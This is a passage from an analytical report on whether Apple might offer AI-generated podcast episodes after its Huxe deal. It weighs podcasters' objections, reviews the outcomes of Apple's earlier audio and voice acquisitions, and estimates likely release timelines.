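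Apple allows AI-generated shows in its directory, but its content guidelines require podcasters to disclose prominently when they use AI to make a material part of a show's audio. This rule suits shows that a publisher releases to the public. If Apple generated an episode for one listener, there would be no outside publisher to hold responsible, and Apple would have to decide how to label the episode and who should correct any errors.

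Apple could also offer private generated episodes without generating any audio itself or using Huxe's technology. It could copy Save to Spotify and accept episodes that listeners make with other companies' AI tools. Listeners can already add a show to Apple Podcasts by pasting in the address of its feed, so someone with enough technical skill can deliver a private programme to the app today. A simple button for this would suit Apple's role as a distributor and leave the cost of production, and most of the blame for mistakes, with others.

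### Objections from podcast makers

Podcast makers could reasonably fear that generated episodes would take their listeners. Someone who plays a five-minute briefing on a twenty-minute commute has a quarter less time to listen to anything else. Short news programmes and explainers are the most exposed because people often play them for the information and don't much mind who reads it.

Spotify says that generated episodes help people discover shows. It reports that more than half of the people who used Prompted Playlists for podcasts found a new podcast. But that feature recommends episodes made by other people, so the figure doesn't measure what happens when Spotify generates the episode itself. A listener who hears a five-minute generated explanation of economics may follow a link to a longer programme, or may feel no need to.

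Podcast makers also have reason to worry about how platforms use their work. A generated episode may repeat what a reporter spent weeks finding out, without payment or credit. Answers to questions about a show depend even more directly on its transcript. A hypothetical show with 100,000 listeners and three ads per episode, at $25 per thousand plays of each ad, earns $7,500 per episode. If a tenth of those listeners asked the app for the main points instead of playing the episode, the show could lose $750. The loss would be smaller if some of them would never have played it anyway.

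Apple has agreed to pay news publishers when Siri AI uses their reporting, and podcasters could ask for similar terms. They would have less bargaining power than the publishers, since few of the millions of shows could hurt Apple by leaving, and most want to be available in every app. Their objections would probably have more influence on how Apple designed a generated audio feature, such as whether it linked to its sources, than on whether Apple built one.

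Complaints about the low quality of AI-generated audio are common, and Engadget's *Spotify is adding more AI gunk for podcasts and audiobooks* calls it "gunk" in the title. For podcast makers, the problem is mainly public shows, because cheap generated series can crowd search results and make a new human show harder to find. Private episodes don't have this effect because they never enter the public directory.

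But privacy also makes errors harder to catch. When a published podcast contains an error, a listener usually reports it, and the maker can correct it for everyone. A private episode has only one listener, who probably asked for it because they didn't know the subject. If the episode falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person may never find out.

The best argument that private briefings won't displace podcasts is that the two may serve different needs. No published show covers a listener's dentist's appointment or their trip to Tokyo next week. Huxe's early users also tended to want their briefing while getting ready, when they might otherwise have listened to the radio or to nothing. The argument is much weaker for daily news summaries, which many podcasters already make.

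### Whether Apple would need Huxe

Spotify's 2024 experiment shows that a large platform can offer generated podcasts using another company's technology. Apple already has its deal with Google, so Huxe's people could save Apple time on podcasts, as with Siri, but wouldn't give it anything it would otherwise lack.

Huxe's skills fit episodes made on request better than they fit anything in the current Podcasts app, so Chawake's guess that the deal could lead to AI-generated podcasts is reasonable. It is safer than Scott's guess because it doesn't say which app would offer them.

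There is roughly a 5% chance that Apple will release generated episodes in Apple Podcasts that draw on Huxe's technology by the end of 2027 (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.35). This estimate multiplies the earlier 70% chance that an important member of Huxe's team joined Apple by an assumed 20% chance that this person works on podcasts and an assumed 35% chance that the work reaches the public in time. The 20% figure is low because Siri has the greater need and seems to have management's attention. Doubling it would raise the estimate to only about 10%.

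The chance that Apple Podcasts will offer generated episodes of any kind by then is higher, because Apple could make them without Huxe's people or code. It would rise further if Spotify reported that millions of subscribers were making Personal Podcasts every week.

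## What followed Apple's earlier audio and voice deals

The guesses about Siri and Apple Podcasts seem plausible partly because of Apple's history. Apple often buys small companies, and people who follow it tend to assume that whatever a startup made will appear in an Apple product a year or two later. If that assumption were reliable, the estimates of 14% for Siri and 5% for Apple Podcasts would be too low.

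Siri is the best example in the assumption's favour. It began as an independent iPhone app, and Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) dates the news of Apple's purchase to 28 April 2010, less than three months after the app came out. The startup's team joined Apple, which kept the name and launched Siri about eighteen months later, in October 2011, as what Fortune (2012) called the marquee feature of the iPhone 4S.

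Siri is a documented case of Apple using technology from a company it bought. A use counts as documented if the evidence goes beyond similarity between the products, such as a shared name, a statement from Apple, or an account by someone who did the work. Often the only evidence is that Apple later released something similar, which it might have built anyway. In other cases, Apple has released nothing much like the startup's product, although the startup's code may be running where users can't see it.

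### Pop Up Archive and podcast search

Pop Up Archive began in 2012, when Berkeley graduate students Anne Wootton and Bailey Smith helped two radio producers make decades of recordings searchable. According to Humanities' *Pop Up Archive Filled a Need for Audio Archiving, and Apple Noticed* (2017), the company's speech-to-text software transcribed 68,000 public radio and television items in a matter of months, with mixed accuracy. The company also ran Audiosear.ch, a podcast search engine. Both services closed on 28 November 2017. A week later, Nieman Lab's *Apple has acquired Pop Up Archive* (2017) first reported the purchase.

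Nicholas Quah, who wrote that report, thought Apple's likely use of the technology was easy to infer, since Apple ran the dominant podcast directory and now had technology for sorting and searching it. Reisinger (2017) made the same prediction in *Why Apple’s Podcasts App Is About to Get a Lot Better*, but admitted near the end that nobody knew when, or if, it would happen.

It was easier to guess how Apple would use Pop Up Archive than how it might use Huxe. Apple had one podcast app, critics had complained for years that it was hard to find anything in it, and Pop Up Archive's whole business was helping people find things in audio. Huxe's technology, however, could plausibly go into several Apple products.

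In June 2019, Apple (2019) told podcasters that listeners would be able to find shows by topics, people and the words in audio transcripts, starting with selected top shows in English. Podnews' *Apple Podcasts transcription search is now live* found the feature working in Apple's test apps, where a search for "Google Pixel" mostly turned up advertisements. The finished version came with iOS 13 in September, almost 22 months after Pop Up Archive closed. Cult of Mac's *How to search podcast transcripts in iOS 13* explained that listeners could search the transcripts but not read them.

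When Apple published an explanation of its podcast search in June 2022, it listed the names of shows, channels and episodes but did not mention transcripts, according to Podnews' *How Apple Podcasts search works*. Apple had either dropped transcript search by then or no longer thought it worth mentioning. Transcripts that people could read came with iOS 17.4 in March 2024, more than six years after the deal. Apple (2024) announced them mainly as an accessibility feature.

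*Podcast Search & Discovery* provides stronger evidence of a link between the 2019 search feature and Pop Up Archive than dates and similarity alone. The web page is by a machine-learning researcher who worked at Pop Up Archive and then, from 2017 to 2021, at Apple. At the startup, the researcher used a statistical method that groups transcripts by the words that tend to occur together, and found more than 80 topics in over 40,000 podcasts. The page describes the researcher's work on search and recommendations for Apple Podcasts as scaling up the startup's ideas. That work included launching a topic-based search across millions of podcasts and training software to punctuate automatic transcripts.

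The page therefore documents Apple's use of Pop Up Archive's people and ideas, but it doesn't mention the company's code. It is one person's account of their own career, and it doesn't date the projects or name the 2019 announcement. Still, the account is specific and the period fits. The readable transcripts of 2024 are harder to credit to the deal because the researcher had left Apple three years earlier.

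Pop Up Archive had also released its speech-recognition models as open source, and they stayed online after the company closed. Apple could have used those models without buying anything. It could get the team and whatever the startup had kept private only through a deal, and the same may well be true of Huxe.

### Scout FM and its stations

Scout FM came closer than Pop Up Archive to what Huxe offered. Its app had stations such as Daily News and Brain Food, which a listener could start with one tap and leave running. Scout FM said in a press release that the stations adapted to what each person played, skipped and marked as a favourite. A short spoken introduction before each episode told drivers what was coming, so they didn't have to look at a screen. But Scout FM chose from existing podcasts and radio shows, whereas Huxe generated its own programmes.

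Apple bought the company in 2020 and shut down the app. Mark Gurman made the deal public that September in a Bloomberg story, which TechCentral republished. He described it as an attempt to improve Apple's podcast service as competition from Spotify grew, much as Scott did with Huxe six years later.

Four days after that story, The Music Network's *Apple's new podcast & CarPlay features after Scout FM buy-out* (2020) went much further, reporting that Apple was integrating the technology, that listeners could expect the changes in early 2021, and that Scout FM would also come to CarPlay and Siri. It gave no source for the date. The claim about CarPlay and Siri seems to misread Gurman's description of the old product as a forecast. He had written that Scout FM "could be integrated with" both in a passage about the existing app, which already worked with CarPlay.

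Apple does not appear to have released any such feature in early 2021. In September 2021, a year after the news, Apple (2021) introduced new recommendations in iOS 15. Someone who listened to arts podcasts would see suggested shows about books, design and food, based on the categories that podcasters had chosen for their own shows. In December 2024, Apple's *Introducing Favorite Categories in iOS 18* (2024) described a way for new listeners to pick the subjects they liked, which is a little closer to Scout FM's approach of asking a few questions first. Both features still give listeners a list of shows to choose from, while Scout FM's selling point was that they didn't have to choose.

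This is at most a weak resemblance, and it has another possible explanation. The researcher from Pop Up Archive describes building rows of topic-based recommendations at Apple between 2017 and 2021, so the new sections in iOS 15 may trace back to Pop Up Archive rather than Scout FM.

Apple has owned Scout FM for six years and, as far as anyone can tell, has not added comparable stations to Apple Podcasts. This is weak evidence that Apple doesn't want Huxe's stations there, although AI-generated programmes were not practical in 2020 and Apple's priorities may have changed.

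### VocalIQ, Voysis and AI Music

Three other deals involved voice software or generated audio. VocalIQ, of Cambridge, England, made dialogue software meant to learn from its failures to understand people. Vanian (2015), in *Why Apple just bought an artificial intelligence startup*, thought it would fit well with Apple's efforts to improve Siri. MacRumors (2015), in *Apple Acquires Speech Technology Startup VocalIQ*, agreed and repeated the Financial Times's suggestion that Apple might use the software in a car. The following May, Gruber (2016) quoted a forecast that the results of Apple's work on a new Siri would begin to show during 2016 and 2017.

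Voysis helped shopping apps understand spoken requests. It had shrunk its software to as little as 25 megabytes, small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. iClarified wrote that Apple would probably use it to enhance Siri. AI Music generated soundtracks that changed to suit the listener. According to MacRumors, it aimed them at marketers, publishers, creative agencies and fitness professionals.

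| Deal | What the company did | Expected use | What Apple released later | After how long | Link beyond resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VocalIQ (2015) | Dialogue software that learned from mistakes | A better Siri, perhaps a car | Siri AI, which can hold a conversation | Nearly 11 years | None evident |
| Voysis (2020) | Voice search for shopping apps | A better Siri | Speech processing for Siri on the device, in iOS 15 | About 17 months | None evident |
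| AI Music (2022) | Soundtracks that adapt to the listener | No obvious single use, though workouts would suit it | Nothing closely similar | Not applicable | None evident |

Apple's later work resembles Voysis's technology, but Apple had bought Xnor.ai, a specialist in running AI on devices, a few months before Voysis, so outsiders can't tell which purchase helped, if either did. AI Music's technology has no visible use, except possibly in AutoMix, which has blended one Apple Music song into the next since 2025. VocalIQ could count as either a resemblance or a deal with no visible use, depending on whether eleven years is too long a gap to suggest a connection.

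Management's priorities may explain VocalIQ's long wait. MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* (2023) relayed an account by The Information, based on interviews with more than three dozen former Apple employees, in which executives dismissed proposals for longer conversations with Siri. If that is right, management didn't want VocalIQ's speciality at the time, however good the software was. Huxe's team could face the same problem if managers give priority to work on an agent.

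### Q.ai, at close to $2 billion

In January 2026 Apple bought Q.ai, an Israeli startup whose technology interprets facial movements and silent speech. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) reports a valuation of close to $2 billion, citing the Financial Times, and suggests the technology could improve Apple's audio products and Siri. MacRumors ranks the deal as Apple's second-biggest acquisition, after the $3 billion purchase of Beats in 2014.

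The $2 billion price of Q.ai is more than 400 times what Huxe had raised from investors. Apple's managers would have to explain a purchase of that size if nothing came of it, so Apple probably has a definite use in mind for Q.ai. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a small deal like Huxe's, because Apple could drop Huxe's technology without anyone noticing.

It is too early to judge the outcome of the Q.ai deal. Q.ai co-founder Aviad Maizels had earlier helped create the company behind Face ID, the iPhone's facial recognition system. Apple bought that company in 2013 and released Face ID in 2017. At the same pace, Q.ai's technology would appear around 2030.

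In October, Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple acquires AI startup that lets musicians rework recorded music* that Apple had made another audio purchase, the Swiss company Samplab. Three audio deals in one year will make it harder for outsiders to trace any new audio feature to a particular deal.

### Apple's "purpose or plans"

Apple refused to discuss its "purpose or plans" for Xnor.ai, using a standard statement that begins "Apple buys smaller technology companies from time to time". It gave reporters the same statement about Pop Up Archive and Voysis. SiliconANGLE's *Apple acquires podcast search engine Pop Up Archive* (2017) pointed out that Apple nearly always issues the statement when it has bought the company, so reporters treat it as confirmation of a deal, though it doesn't explain why Apple made the purchase.

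Nobody seems to have obtained the statement about Huxe, and reporters had less need of it because the deal was already in the EU register.

Apple sometimes announces its plans for a company it buys. When it bought Primephonic, a classical music service, in 2021, it said it would fold the service into Apple Music and launch a separate classical app, which came out in March 2023, about nineteen months later. Apple's silence about Huxe could therefore be weak evidence that no product is planned. For example, if Apple at first said nothing about 90% of the deals that lead to a product and 98% of those that don't, its silence would lower a 14% chance of a product to 13%.

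Even that small change may be too much to expect with Huxe, because Primephonic had subscribers who needed to know what would happen to their service, whereas Huxe had already said goodbye to its users.

### How much five cases can tell

Of the five deals old enough to judge, only Pop Up Archive led to a documented use. If the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such deals with a documented use would run from under 1% to about 72%, which is too wide to estimate how likely Apple is to use Huxe's technology.

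These deals were also selected because they involve audio or voice, not at random, and another measure of similarity to Huxe would bring in different companies. Cue, which Apple bought in 2013 for more than $40 million, had an app that searched a user's email to produce a personal agenda. That makes it a closer match for Huxe's morning briefing than Voysis is, although it had nothing to do with audio. Two years later, iOS 9 began suggesting calendar events it had found in email, so including Cue would add at least a resemblance between an acquired product and a later Apple feature.

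Many of Apple's purchases attract little attention, and some stay secret for a long time. Apple's purchase of Camerai, a photography startup listed in the MacRumors archive, reportedly took about a year and a half to become public. The outcomes are even easier to miss than the deals. Pop Up Archive is the only one of the five with a documented use, and without a former employee's account of podcast search on a personal website, it would count only as a resemblance.

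The Huxe deal also differs in form, because all five earlier deals were purchases and this one was not. Bergmann treats it as a third kind of deal, alongside the purchases for billions and the quiet small ones. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the link between Pop Up Archive and Apple Podcasts depends on a person, and Apple can hire people without owning their old company. But it matters a great deal if nobody from Huxe joined Apple.

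Those who did join may be working on something else. Apple acquired DarwinAI, whose technology inspected components during manufacturing, to build up its AI team before a round of generative AI features. Inductiv's engineers went to work on Siri, machine learning and data science, which together cover a wide range of projects. These earlier deals don't rule out that a designer from Huxe is now working on health summaries or the HomePod's screenless controls.

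### Which releases could contain the work

The earlier deals are more useful for estimating how long a product might take. Siri took about eighteen months, Primephonic's app nineteen and podcast search almost twenty-two. The typical time is probably longer, because these are only the cases with a known connection and they leave out projects that took longer or failed. The same intervals would end between December 2027 and April 2028 if counted from 9 June 2026, when Apple reported the Huxe deal.

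Apple's release calendar narrows the possibilities further. Apple (2026) says developers could test Siri AI from its announcement on 8 June, so most of what would ship in September already existed when Apple reported the deal the next day. Apple normally follows its September release with smaller updates, some of which add features, such as favourite podcast categories in a December update and readable transcripts in a March one.

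The future dates below and the judgments in the last column are inferences from those habits. Apple has announced no connection between any of these releases and Huxe.

| Release | Date | Time since 9 June 2026 | Room for work begun after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 27 | September 2026 | 14 weeks | Almost none, apart from small fixes |
| iOS 27 winter update | Around December 2026 | 6 months | Minor changes to voices or wording |
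| iOS 27 spring update | March or April 2027 | 9 to 10 months | A simple feature, if work began at once |
| iOS 28 | Presented in June 2027, released in September | 12 months to the presentation, 15 to the release | A substantial feature |
| iOS 28 spring update | March or April 2028 | 21 to 22 months | A substantial feature, at about the pace of podcast search |

The starting date is the earliest possible, because Apple had not yet carried out the deal when it reported it. If the first of Huxe's staff arrived in September, every interval in the table would be about three months shorter, leaving only nine months of work before Apple presented iOS 28.

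Apple can move faster, and a briefing that builds on Siri's existing Personal Update would be a smaller job than a new podcast search engine. But the spring update already has to include Apple's planned improvements to how Siri controls Apple's own apps. If a polished programme with two hosts does appear in that update, Apple probably began work on it before anyone from Huxe could have arrived.
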